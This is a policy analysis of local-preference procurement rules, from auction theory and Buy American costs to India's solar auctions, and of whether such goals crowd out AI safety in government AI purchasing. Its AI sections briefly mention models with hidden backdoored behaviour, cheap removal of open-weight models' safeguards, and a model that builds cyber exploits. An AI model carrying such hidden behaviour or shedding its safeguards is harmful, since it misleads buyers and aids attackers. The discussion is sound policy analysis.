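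The damage can be worse if a single company makes all the domestic parts. Without the rule, that company can't charge much more than the foreign price. Once manufacturers need its parts to comply, it can raise its price and may even produce less than before.

Content rules can also hurt domestic suppliers when foreign prices rise. Suppose the foreign price rises from $10 to $12. Domestic suppliers would gain under a tariff, but they lose under a rule that fixes the domestic share of parts. Buses become more expensive, so manufacturers buy fewer parts in total, and domestic suppliers sell half of a smaller number. A government that adopted the rule for fear of foreign shortages could see its own suppliers shrink as imports became scarce. In Lambson's model, domestic production rises instead if the government defines the requirement by value added.

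### When favouring the expensive bidder saves money

McAfee and McMillan showed that a modest price preference for domestic firms can lower what the government pays, even though it sometimes makes the buyer reject the lowest bid. If domestic firms have higher costs, foreign firms can win without bidding as low as they could, and a preference forces them to bid lower.

Suppose one domestic and one foreign firm compete for a contract. The domestic firm's cost is $100. The foreign firm's cost is either $80 or $95, with equal probability. The two firms know each other's costs, but the government doesn't. Bids are in whole dollars. The table shows what the government pays.

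| Rule | If the foreign cost is $80 | If the foreign cost is $95 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | $99, foreign firm wins | $99, foreign firm wins | $99 |
| 10% preference | $90, foreign firm wins | $104, domestic firm wins | $97 |
| 30% preference | $103, domestic firm wins | $123, domestic firm wins | $113 |
| Ban on foreign bids | Whatever the domestic firm can get | Whatever the domestic firm can get | No limit except the buyer's budget |

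Without a preference, the foreign firm can win by bidding just under $100. With a 10 percent preference, a bid of $99 would count as almost $109, so a foreign firm with a cost of $80 cuts its bid to $90. The government saves $9 in that case, but it loses $5 in the other case, where the domestic firm wins because of the preference. With a 30 percent preference, the foreign firm can't win, and the domestic firm raises its price.

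In more realistic simulations with two firms on each side, McAfee and McMillan found that the best preference was about a third of the cost difference. When domestic firms' costs were 50 percent higher on average, the best preference was 16.6 percent, and it lowered the expected price by 1.5 percent compared to no preference. When their costs were only 10 percent higher, the best preference saved just 0.2 percent. If domestic firms have lower costs, the same reasoning implies that the government should favour the foreign bidders. In one such simulation, a 25 percent local preference raised the price by 9.6 percent.

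Excluding foreign firms cost the government far more than giving domestic firms a 10 percent preference. With only two domestic bidders, it paid 25 percent more when domestic firms' costs were 10 percent higher than foreign firms' costs, and 55 percent more when they were 50 percent higher.

A ban does less harm in a competitive market for ordinary goods. The paper *Government Procurement* finds that a ban has no effect if the government wants less than domestic firms already produce at the world price. Suppose domestic firms make 1,000 desks a year and the government needs 300. It can buy all 300 at home, and private customers who would have bought those desks can buy imported ones instead. If the government needs 1,500, the ban raises the price it pays, at least until new domestic firms enter the market. This reasoning offers no reassurance about products that only a few firms in the world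 can make.

### Bidders who stay away

McAfee and McMillan assume a fixed number of bidders. In practice, preparing a bid costs money, and a firm that expects to lose to a favoured rival may not submit one.

California gives small firms a 5 percent preference on road contracts funded by the state alone, but not on those with federal money. *Are bid preferences benign?* (Marion, 2007) found that costs were 3.8 percent higher on the contracts with the preference, and attributes the difference to fewer bids from large, low-cost firms. If the same firms had bid regardless, 5 percent would have been close to the best level, which is consistent with the theory. However, state and federally aided projects may differ in ways the comparison doesn't capture.

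Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011), in *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions*, reached a milder conclusion about the same programme. They used data on 697 state-funded projects from 2002 to 2005 to estimate firms' costs, then simulated the auctions without the preference. The programme changed the cost by no more than 1.5 percent overall, partly because small and large firms had similar costs on many projects. It changed the winner in only 5 percent of projects. Small firms got 15 percent of the money, short of the state's 25 percent target.

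The results for one common type of project depend heavily on whether firms can choose not to bid. The state would pay least by giving small firms a discount of about 20 percent if the number of bidders were fixed, but by giving large firms a discount of 50 percent if firms can decide whether to bid.

Currier (2025), in *Competition and the Cost of U.S. Infrastructure*, estimates from two decades of state highway auctions that one more bidder lowers the price by about 10 percent. That is several times the best saving in McAfee and McMillan's examples, so a preference that drives away even one serious competitor will probably cost more than it saves.

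Preferences work more as theory predicts where bidding costs little. *Affirmative action as a cost cutting tool in procurement markets* (Mummalaneni, 2026) studied small purchases of goods such as canned food and office paper by public bodies in Virginia. In 2006 the favoured vendors had much higher costs than the rest, and simulations suggest that an 18 percent discount for them would have cut spending by 1.56 percent. The next year the state narrowed the favoured group, and the two groups' costs became similar. The best discount would then have saved only 0.016 percent.

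Set-asides do worse than preferences because they exclude the strongest competitors. Athey, Coey and Levin (2013), in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, examined timber auctions by the US Forest Service, which reserved 14 percent of its sales for small firms. The government is the seller in these auctions, so less competition lowers the price. Reserving a sale reduced the government's revenue by about 5 percent and the total value that buyers and seller got from the timber by 17 percent. The losses would have been larger if more small firms hadn't turned up to bid.

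The researchers then simulated a 6 percent subsidy for small bidders in every sale. Small firms would have won as much timber as under the set-asides, and prices would have been 4 percent higher. The researchers built their model using only unrestricted sales, and it predicted prices and participation in the set-aside sales to within 5 percent.

### What Buy American rules cost per job

The studies of roads and timber measure auction outcomes, but Congress passed the Buy American Act to create jobs. *The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many jobs the Act has created and at what cost.

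The first difficulty was measuring how much less the government imports than private buyers do. Earlier comparisons across countries used international trade tables, but customs records don't show who ends up using an import. The tables are therefore built on the assumption that, within each industry, government and private buyers import the same share of what they buy, so they can't show a government's bias against imports.

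Bombardini and colleagues used 32 million federal contract records from 2001 to 2019. In manufacturing, foreign firms supplied only 2.8 percent of what the government bought in 2014, compared with 27.6 percent for the economy as a whole. In 84 percent of industries, the government's import share was less than a tenth of the overall share.

The law isn't the only possible reason for the gap. Foreign firms may find American procurement procedures confusing, and officials may know local firms better. European governments also buy disproportionately from nearby suppliers, although EU rules are meant to keep public contracts open to firms from other member states. To separate these effects from the law's, the researchers looked at goods that American agencies bought for use in Europe, where the Buy American Act doesn't apply. In their most cautious estimate, such general difficulties explained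 about half of the gap.

They then used a model of trade and employment to simulate removing the Act. If the law explained the whole gap, removing it would eliminate about 100,000 manufacturing jobs, and Americans would gain $132,100 to $137,700 for each job lost. Under the cautious estimate, just over 50,000 jobs would be lost, and Americans would gain $111,500 to $132,300 for each. Both simulations kept the restrictions in industries important to national security.

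These sums are much more than most factory workers earn in a year, but the jobs matter to the places that have them. In a separate analysis, Bombardini and colleagues found that when federal purchases from an area rose by $2,947 per worker over five years, the share of working-age people there with manufacturing jobs rose by 0.47 percentage points. A politician who cares about a particular town might think these jobs are worth a high price. But the estimate concerns government spending generally and doesn't show that a local preference is the best way to help the town.

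The planned increase in the required share of American components, to 75 percent, looks like a worse bargain. The model predicts 41,300 more manufacturing jobs at $154,000 to $237,800 each. In 2014 the 50 percent rule forced a change only in computers and electronics, because manufacturers in other industries already used enough American parts. A 75 percent rule would affect several more industries, which employ fewer people per dollar of output. It would also raise costs in regions that sell a lot to the government, making public purchases more expensive.

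All these figures depend on the model's assumptions about how easily workers change jobs and firms change suppliers. The finding that a stricter content rule costs more per job is probably more reliable than the exact amounts, since companies make the easiest substitutions first.

### Solar panels in India

*The short-term costs of local content requirements* (Probst, Anatolitis and colleagues, 2020) reports that governments have introduced more than 140 local content requirements since 2008, 71 percent of them in developing and emerging economies. Few of these rules are easy to evaluate, because there is usually nothing to compare them with. India made a comparison possible by running two kinds of solar power auction at the same time. One kind required developers to use solar cells and panels made in India, and the other let them buy from anywhere.

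Probst and colleagues collected 277 bids by 85 firms in 28 auctions between 2014 and 2017. Indian panel makers were more likely to enter the restricted auctions, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the firms. The content requirement raised the price of electricity by about 6 percent. Panels made up 42 percent of a project's cost, which implies that Indian panels were about 14 percent more expensive than foreign ones. The requirement cost the government an extra $55 million to $70 million for 0.8 gigawatts of capacity. Developers completed 97 percent of projects both with and without the requirement.

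The benefits are harder to judge. India's production of solar panels rose from 0.2 to 0.8 gigawatts a year, which is hard to explain without the requirement. But imports grew faster, so Indian firms' share of the domestic market fell from 12 to 8 percent. Exports didn't grow. Indian and foreign panels both became about 60 percent cheaper, and the price gap between them stayed the same.

Indian inventors also filed more solar patents, but the increase had started before the policy. In *The impact of local content requirements on domestic innovation*, Scheifele and Münch compared firms that entered the restricted auctions with similar firms that didn't, and found no significant difference in patent growth. Their sample of 113 firms was too small to detect a modest effect, and four years may not be long enough for one to appear.

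Scheifele and Münch also report that the restricted auctions set fewer quality standards and attracted fewer bidders. They don't show that the content requirement led to fewer standards, but a government that has already excluded most of the world's panel makers has a reason to avoid excluding more bidders through quality standards.

### The case for local preference

A four-year study is too short to settle the infant-industry argument, which concerns long-term effects. New industries often have high costs because their firms lack experience and scale. Protection gives these firms time to learn, and the country may end up with a competitive industry it would otherwise never have had.

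The case for protection works only if the later gains exceed the early costs. Suppose a local content rule costs the government $70 million a year for five years, $350 million in total. If the industry then becomes cheaper than its foreign rivals and saves buyers $50 million a year, the rule pays for itself after another seven years, ignoring interest. But if investors could expect to keep those savings as profit, they might have paid for the early losses themselves. The case is stronger when the benefits spread to other firms, for example because workers take their skills to new employers.

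Supporters most often cite China, which had local content requirements for clean technology between 1997 and 2009 and now has some of the world's strongest makers of wind turbines and solar panels. The requirements may have helped turbine makers in particular, but China also had a huge home market and plenty of cheap credit. Its solar firms grew at first mainly by exporting, and a domestic content rule does little to explain export growth.

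In the early 1960s, American military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits the country produced, and these orders helped firms learn to make them cheaply. The buyers wanted performance that foreign firms couldn't yet match, so this case is better evidence for placing large early orders than for excluding foreign competitors.

Bombardini and colleagues found almost no sign that Buy American rules help industries that become more productive as they grow, because the rules are no stricter in those industries than in others. Even if the government rearranged the restrictions to fit such industries perfectly, Americans would gain only $3.69 each, and 13,700 jobs would disappear. The model includes gains from an industry's size but not from its years of experience, so it may underestimate the benefits of learning. Still, a preference that applies to nearly everything the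 government buys is a poor way to support a few promising industries.

Security of supply is a better reason for local preference in some markets. During the Covid-19 pandemic, delays to shipments of Chinese panels held up solar projects in India. A government might reasonably pay 6 percent more for electricity to reduce that risk. But local preference reduces it only for the parts a country can make itself. India's rule required domestic cells and panels when the country had almost no capacity to make the silicon wafers that go into the cells. Its cell factories would be little help in a shortage if they couldn't import wafers.

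Temporary protection is also hard to end, since the firms that benefit from it will lobby to keep it. Probst and colleagues note that in several countries the weaker firms closed only after the government phased out its local content requirement. Studies that end before those closures may miss some of the policy's benefits, because the surviving firms may be the efficient ones.

### What trade rules allow

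World trade rules normally forbid governments to favour domestic products over imports, but they exempt goods that a government buys for its own use. A government may therefore be able to require domestic solar panels on its own ministry buildings, though it can't order private companies to install them.

India tried to use this exemption to defend its solar auctions. The World Trade Organization ruled for the United States in September 2016 because the government was buying electricity, not panels. PV Tech's *India's SECI scraps 150MW local content solar tender in Rajasthan* reports that India had to phase out its local content requirement and brought its own complaint about renewable energy programmes in eight American states. India later planned another 12 gigawatts of solar power from domestic panels, this time linked to purchasing by public bodies. Probst and colleagues describe this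 as a way around the ruling. They also note that many illegal content requirements survive because other countries have economic or political reasons not to challenge them.

The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement goes further, but it binds only the members that choose to join, which include the United States, the European Union and Japan but not India. Members must treat each other's suppliers no worse than their own and may not demand local content. These duties apply only to purchases above certain values and to the agencies, goods and services that each member has agreed to include. The first version, which took effect in 1981, left out defence contracts and purchases by state and local governments. Many members have since added some of their regional and local bodies.

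The United States meets its obligations by waiving the Buy American preference for eligible products from its partners, so a Japanese manufacturer can often compete for a large federal contract on equal terms with an American one.

The agreement also has a security exception. It lets a member take any action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests when it buys weapons or anything else "indispensable for national security" or national defence. The words "it considers" leave much of the judgment to the buying government, so a government that wants to exclude a foreign supplier of sensitive equipment can usually find a legal argument for doing so.

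Safety requirements that apply equally to all suppliers need no such exception. The agreement lets buyers set technical requirements as long as these don't create unnecessary obstacles to trade. A buyer may require a bus to stop within a certain distance, wherever its manufacturer is based. It would have a much weaker case for accepting only tests from a laboratory that foreign manufacturers couldn't use.

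## Do local preference and other goals crowd out AI safety?

A government buying AI usually wants a safe system, but also a low price, quick delivery and perhaps a domestic supplier. Goal crowding-out happens when adding one of these goals makes the buyer sacrifice another, in this case safety.

The economist Jan Tinbergen gave a general reason to expect other goals to crowd out AI safety. In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), he argued that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. An agency picking one vendor for one contract has, in effect, a single instrument, so it can't combine one bidder's nationality with another's level of safety.

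The rule matters only when the goals conflict. If the domestic vendors are also the safest, one choice achieves both goals. A buyer can also use more than one policy instrument. It can set a minimum safety standard and let bidders compete on everything else, or it can buy the safest product and support domestic developers separately, such as through research grants.

### How a preference can cost safety

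Local preference could make the benefits agency's chatbot less safe in four ways. The most direct is by reducing the number of eligible bidders. A ban on foreign vendors excludes their products regardless of how safe they are, and a rule about components can also exclude domestic vendors that use foreign parts.

A milder preference keeps everyone in the competition but gives domestic bidders extra points, which can outweigh a rival's points for safety.

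The preference can also leave less money for testing. Suppose the agency has $1 million and plans to pay the vendor $900,000 and spend $100,000 on its own tests. If the preference raises the vendor's price by 6 percent, about as much as India's content requirement raised the price of solar power, the agency has only $46,000 left for tests. This won't always happen, since a modest preference can sometimes lower prices and the agency might get a bigger budget.

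Finally, officials have limited time. If two reviewers have 80 hours between them and spend 50 tracing where the product's components came from, they have 30 left for the safety evidence. This form of crowding out is the hardest to detect, because the contract can contain every safety term even if nobody has time to enforce them.

### One auction under six rules

Suppose three vendors bid for the chatbot, and the agency scores each out of 100 for price and for safety, with cheaper bids getting higher price scores. Price counts for 70 percent of the total and safety for 30 percent. In this invented example, foreign bidder A gets 80 for price and 90 for safety, domestic bidder B gets 85 and 60, and domestic bidder C gets 60 and 75.

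| Rule | A (foreign) | B (domestic) | C (domestic) | Winner | Winner's safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 83 | 77.5 | 64.5 | A | 90 |
| 10 extra points for domestic bidders | 83 | 87.5 | 74.5 | B | 60 |
| 10 extra points, safety minimum of 70 | 83 | Excluded | 74.5 | A | 90 |
| Domestic bidders only | Excluded | 77.5 | 64.5 | B | 60 |
| Domestic bidders only, safety minimum of 70 | Excluded | Excluded | 64.5 | C | 75 |
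| Domestic bidders only, safety minimum of 80 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Nobody | None |

The ten-point preference gives the contract to B instead of A, which lowers the winner's safety score from 90 to 60 even though the agency still gives safety the same weight. A led by 5.5 points before the preference, so it would still have won if the preference had been 5 points.

The agency could respond by giving safety more weight. If that weight is w, A scores 80 + 10w and B, with its extra points, scores 95 − 25w, so A wins only if w is above about 43 percent. Without the preference, A would win with w above about 14 percent. A buyer that adds a preference without raising the safety weight therefore makes safety less important, even though its stated weight hasn't changed.

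A safety minimum of 70 works better in this example because it rules out B, so A wins despite the preference. But a minimum works well only if there are enough bidders. If the agency excludes foreign vendors, C wins under the same minimum, even though it is worse than A on both price and safety. With a minimum of 80, the agency gets no chatbot, and its officials will be under pressure to lower the minimum.

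Local preference can also improve safety. Suppose the foreign bidder scores 85 for price and 60 for safety, and its only rival, a domestic firm, scores 75 and 80. Without a preference, the foreign firm wins by one point. A ten-point preference gives the domestic firm the contract and raises the winner's safety score from 60 to 80.

So whether a preference reduces safety depends on who bids. To prove that it did in a real purchase, a researcher would need to find a safer bid that lost, or a safer vendor that didn't bid, because of the preference. Agencies rarely publish losing bids in enough detail to show this, so most of the AI evidence consists of rules and proposals. A document that lists both domestic origin and safety doesn't show that one displaced the other.

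### From "only American" to open models

A draft AI clause from the US General Services Administration in March 2026 came close to the domestic-only rule in the table. It would require contractors to use "only American AI Systems", defined as those "developed and produced in the United States", and would ban AI components made, developed or controlled by a non-US entity. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* pointed out that the ban would cover open-source model components from abroad.

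Contractors objected that hardly any modern product could comply with the ban. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) called it "overly broad" and argued that even companies with American headquarters often use cloud servers around the world, train on foreign data, employ developers overseas and rely on international open-source software. The coalition represents vendors that wanted a looser rule, but its description of how companies build AI is fair. An agency that applied the ban strictly might have had few bids left to compare for safety.

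GSA's draft was also stricter about origin than about safety. It banned foreign components but set no minimum level of safety. An agency and a vendor could agree to change the paragraph that required notice of weaker guardrails, but not the one that required American AI. A contractor had to give 30 days' notice before bringing in a new AI provider, but could report weaker guardrails up to a week after identifying them.

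The draft also required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with rules other than the federal government's. This apparently included changes made to meet European safety law. The draft set no penalty for such changes, but a cautious vendor might have wondered how officials would react to them.

GSA dropped the ban in June. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors now had to "maximize" their use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, under US law and without foreign control. They could use incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, if these created no security or foreign-control risk. This replaced the ban with a preference, but contractors can't tell how much extra cost or lost safety they should accept to use an American model.

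GSA also made its purpose clearer with the June draft, when it asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly change a model's answers while the contracting company stayed the same. This is a security concern, so a rule that addresses it does more than favour American industry.

The remaining dispute was about open models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the June text might exclude open-source AI, according to Will. PSC welcomed the move to risk-based screening of foreign ownership, but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, so they often have no contract with the companies that use the model and nobody to receive the government's terms.

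Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass the terms on origin and foreign control down to open-source components or to a "fully open model", whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and training data. According to Will, this exception doesn't cover open-weight models, whose developers keep the training code and data private.

This distinction matters for security because outsiders can search published code and training data for signs of tampering, but they can learn much less from a file of billions of weights. A fully open model can still be unsafe, since it might be good at cyberattacks and anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

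This history offers more evidence that the two goals coexisted than that one displaced the other. GSA backed down on origin but kept its main safety terms. It weakened the term on testing tools, but nothing links that change to its preference for American suppliers. Other goals could more plausibly crowd out safety by taking up attention. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) described the March draft as the most comprehensive attempt yet to define AI contractors' obligations. Because the clause covered so much, companies and officials spent months arguing over origin, neutrality and data. They might otherwise have spent some of that time on safety.

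American agencies also lose less from an American-only rule than other governments would from their own domestic-only rules, because the leading frontier developers are American. An American competition for a frontier model may have no bidder like Bidder A, the foreign firm with the best safety score, though a competition for a smaller, specialized system could have one.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

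The argument for excluding foreign AI is strongest for Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

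Many companies have already chosen Chinese AI models. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each, and estimated that replacing one would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

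The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares this to Huawei's network equipment. Small carriers kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. An AI model may be harder to remove because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

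*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want systematic evaluations of Chinese models, a list of the AI components in each product, and a national effort to build American open-weight models.

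The report describes several dangers, and a purchasing ban helps with only some of them. One is that user data might reach China. The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces this risk, and a buyer could require American servers without banning the model.

Hidden behaviour is a better reason for a ban on Chinese models. The committees found that these models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. If a buyer can't test for a backdoor, the developer's legal duties to a hostile government are useful evidence about the risk. A rule about origin can then be a safety requirement, though a crude one.

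A ban does much less to prevent misuse, because criminals can download an open-weight model whether or not federal contractors use it. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyber exploits by itself. An American developer judged it comparable at this to Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

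The proposed American alternative would have the same weakness, because attackers could also remove the safeguards from an equally capable American model if its developer published the weights. The government would depend less on China and face less risk of hidden Chinese influence, but the danger of misuse would stay the same or grow. An agency that assumes American models are safe could miss this, so agencies should ask the same questions about dangerous capabilities wherever a model comes from.

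The ban also needn't cover every foreign country. In June 2025, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar agencies from buying models from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries without approval from Congress and the Office of Management and Budget, MeriTalk reported. Under that rule, bidder A in the auction above could still compete if it were British or Canadian. Limiting the ban to countries that pose a security risk addresses most of the danger that GSA's March draft targeted and excludes far fewer vendors.

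The House report recommends a policy, so it can't show whether the policy would displace safety. Its proposals for evaluations and component lists would give buyers more safety information than they have now. If Congress adopted the ban but not those proposals, agencies would know where a model came from but little else about it.

### What domestic control can add

Supporters of domestic suppliers also make arguments about safety. A government can inspect a domestic developer's offices, question its staff under oath and give some of them security clearances. It can also sue the developer where the company holds its assets. These powers matter more for frontier AI than for most products because much of the evidence about safety is inside the company.

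Of two otherwise identical bids, the one from a company the government can hold to account is worth more. If a foreign vendor's fact sheet contains a false test result, for example, the government might win a fraud suit and still recover nothing because the vendor has no American assets.

Buyers can ask a foreign vendor for most of the advantages a domestic one offers. An agency can require a local legal entity that accepts liability, servers in the country, access for inspectors and a promise that nobody abroad can alter the model. GSA moved partly toward this approach in June, when it replaced the word "American" with criteria on jurisdiction and control, although it still required incorporation in the United States.

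A contract can't solve every problem of this kind. If a foreign government orders its own company to switch off a service or hand over data, the company may have to obey, even if it promised the customer otherwise. This fear is behind Europe's main proposal on the subject, and European buyers worry mostly about the American government.

### Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the Commission wants to increase the EU's computing capacity and make it less dependent on non-EU companies for cloud and AI computing services. American firms dominate almost every major layer of the software that Europeans use.

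The Commission has some recent evidence for its concern. Anthropic disabled models during the American export restrictions of June 2026. A European ministry that had built its benefits system on one of them would have lost access to that model because of a decision in Washington.

The proposal has four assurance levels. How many vendors could qualify depends on what each level requires and which level a public buyer chooses. An American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt could meet a level that only required data to stay in Europe. It would fail a level that excluded any provider subject to orders from a non-EU government, wherever it kept its servers. Several European organizations support the proposal, while critics, most of them from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

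Neither of the Commission's two problems is about how a model behaves. A provider could have European owners, staff and servers and still run a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities. The EU covers model safety separately in its AI Act. Using one instrument for independence and another for safety is roughly what Tinbergen would have advised.

But a preference for local suppliers can still affect AI safety when a public body buys an AI system. A European ministry that demands the highest level of independence may no longer be able to use the best American models, at least as their developers normally sell them. It might turn to a European developer, which could be just as careful. Or it might choose a European cloud company running a Chinese open-weight model, if the rules cover who operates the computers but not who trained the model. The model would then run on European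 servers, but its safeguards could be removed.

This is a prediction about a proposal that was not yet law in mid-November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before it takes effect, and either could add a requirement on model safety or change who qualifies. For now, the proposal shows that Europe is pursuing independence and safety at the same time, and no purchase has yet tested whether the two goals conflict.

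### Price, speed and neutrality

Price is the oldest goal competing with safety, though local preference gets much of the attention. In the auction above, B would win without any preference if safety counted for less than 14 percent of the score. An agency that gives safety 10 percent would therefore choose B, the result that critics of local preference fear. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security and safety "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". His claim is too sweeping, since some customers do pay for security, but it fits the spread of Chinese models that the House committees describe.

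The clearest example of a goal displacing a requirement also involves cost. The Pentagon suspended a settled plan for outside certification under CMMC, its cybersecurity programme for contractors, giving cost as one of its reasons. CMMC concerns suppliers' computer security, so it is an imperfect guide to AI models, but the evidence that one goal gave way to another is much better here than for any of the rules on domestic AI.

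Pressure for speed can also crowd out safety. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly ranked speed above one kind of safety, treating delay as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It is unclear from the memorandum which tests, if any, the department shortened as a result. But a long review can waste time if it mostly produces paperwork, and an agency that takes two years to approve a chatbot may leave its staff using something worse.

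Political neutrality competes with safety mainly for attention and money. Under GSA's March draft, vendors had to pay for a model's removal only if it had violated the "Unbiased AI Principles". This gave them a reason to assign more compliance staff to neutrality than to dangerous capabilities.

GSA later cut most of that language, which Tillipman considered unworkable "both technically and contractually" (quoted in Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). But GSA kept the right to test for ideological content as well as for safety, and an agency with the staff for only one set of tests will have to choose between them.

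Safety and political neutrality can also conflict in how a model should behave. If a chatbot declines to compile a file on peaceful protesters and explains why, officials may disagree about whether the refusal is a safeguard or ideology. But a test for political bias can also help with accuracy by revealing that a model gives false answers about benefit rules. No agency is publicly known to have skipped a safety test to run a neutrality test.

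Together, these requirements may also reduce the number of bidders, even if each is tolerable alone. Ross Nodurft, head of the industry group Alliance for Digital Innovation, said parts of the final clause could still "hamper technology companies from participating" in the government market. He didn't name any company that had withdrawn.

### Safety as cover for local preference

Officials can also use a safety or social requirement to favour local firms. In 2016 and 2017, several French regions and towns adopted "Molière clauses", which required workers on public building sites to understand French. Supporters said workers who couldn't follow instructions were in danger. The clauses also made it harder for companies to use posted workers, employees whom firms in other EU countries send to France temporarily.

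In December 2017 a court in Lyon struck down the version adopted by the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, finding that the region's real purpose was to exclude posted workers and favour regional companies. The same month, France's highest administrative court upheld a narrower clause from the Pays de la Loire region, which required contractors to pay for an interpreter where workers needed one to understand their rights or the safety instructions for dangerous tasks. A foreign company could comply by hiring an interpreter, and workers got the protection the clause was meant to provide.

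Environmental criteria can have a similar effect. French public canteens cannot reserve contracts for local farmers, but they can give points to suppliers that buy directly from farms, which tends to help farms nearby. Counting the safety or environmental terms in a contract can therefore overstate how much the buyer cares about either. However, these examples don't show how often French officials misuse such criteria, and direct purchasing may have real benefits.

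An AI buyer could favor domestic vendors by accepting safety tests only from a domestic laboratory, or by requiring a vendor's whole safety team to work in the country. A foreign developer with excellent tests would lose to a domestic one with weaker tests, and the buyer would describe the requirement in the contract as a safety measure. An agency that needs quick answers from the safety team can require a reply within 24 hours and let the vendor decide where the team works.

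## How does buying compare with regulating?

An agency can refuse to buy an untested chatbot, but unlike a regulator, it can't stop the vendor from selling it to a hospital. Purchasing rules reach only companies that want public contracts, while a law can reach everyone who sells in the country. The difference is large for frontier AI, because a leading developer may earn less than 1 percent of its revenue from government agencies.

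Purchasing rules are usually faster to make than regulations. GSA's AI clause took about seven months from first draft to taking effect, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A president can move faster still. On March 26, 2026, President Trump ordered new contract terms against diversity programmes he considers discriminatory and gave officials 60 days to issue guidance, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts.

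Purchasing rules made this quickly can also be revoked quickly. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors to take affirmative action against job discrimination. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in 2026 he used the same purchasing power against some of the programmes contractors had adopted. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by most employers, remained in force because only Congress can repeal it.

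A regulator, unlike a government buyer, can fine a company that has never sold anything to the government. But a buyer often needs less proof to act. If a vendor's safety evidence is unconvincing, the agency can choose a better bid without showing that the vendor broke any law.

The two approaches also spread costs differently. Taxpayers pay for purchasing requirements through higher bids, while companies and all their customers bear the cost of a law. Checking is cheaper for a regulator because it can evaluate a model once on everyone's behalf. If 400 agencies each spend $20,000 evaluating the same model, they spend $8 million in total.

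### Why economists prefer a fee

*Assessment of Green Public Procurement as a Policy Tool* (Brännlund, Lundberg and Marklund, 2009) compares green purchasing with a tax on each unit of pollution. It concludes that governments shouldn't use green purchasing when their main concern is to reduce pollution at the lowest cost.

Suppose firms A and B need to cut their pollution by 30 tonnes in total. Each further tonne costs more to cut than the one before, and the cost rises faster for A. The zth tonne costs A about 2z dollars and B about z dollars, so cutting z tonnes costs A about z² dollars in total and B about z²/2 dollars.

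| Policy | A cuts | B cuts | Total cut | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of $20 per tonne | 10 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 30 tonnes | $300 |
| Same requirement for all bidders, and both comply | 15 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 30 tonnes | $337.50 |
| Same requirement for all bidders, but B doesn't bid | 15 tonnes | 0 | 15 tonnes | $225 |

With the fee, each firm cuts pollution until the next tonne would cost more than $20, so the last tonne costs both firms the same. With the purchasing requirement, the last tonne costs A $30 and B $15. Society would save money if A cut a little less and B a little more.

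A buyer could get the cheaper result by requiring 10 tonnes from A and 20 from B, but it would need to know each firm's costs. It would also have to treat bidders differently, which SNS points out European procurement law may not allow. If B decides the contract isn't worth the trouble, the policy also misses its target. Lundberg and Marklund again found that green purchasing doesn't reduce emissions at the lowest cost to society (*Green Public Procurement as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, 2012).

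A fee also gives firms a reason to keep cutting pollution, because they pay for whatever remains. A firm that has met a fixed requirement gains nothing by exceeding it unless the buyer also gives points for that.

Brännlund and colleagues allow some exceptions. Officials who set a fee can't be sure how much pollution it will prevent, and correcting a fee that is too low takes time. They draw on work by the economist Martin Weitzman to suggest that a fixed requirement may be better when the damage from extra pollution rises steeply compared to the cost of preventing it. Purchasing can also influence foreign firms, but only if the buyer has a significant share of the international market.

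### Can a government put a price on AI risk?

An agency can charge a fee for AI failures only if it can count them. The European Union, for example, lets public buyers include environmental damage in a product's cost only if they can express it in money and monitor it. Some AI failures would pass that test. Benefits agencies could charge their vendors $200 for every claimant a chatbot misinforms, and each vendor would then reduce errors in whatever way it found cheapest. For failures like these, an agency can follow the economists' advice within an ordinary contract.

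Catastrophic risks are much harder to price. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The right fee would be $1 billion. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the right fee would be $10 billion. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to choose between the two. Making the developer pay afterwards doesn't solve the problem, since no company could pay $10 trillion.

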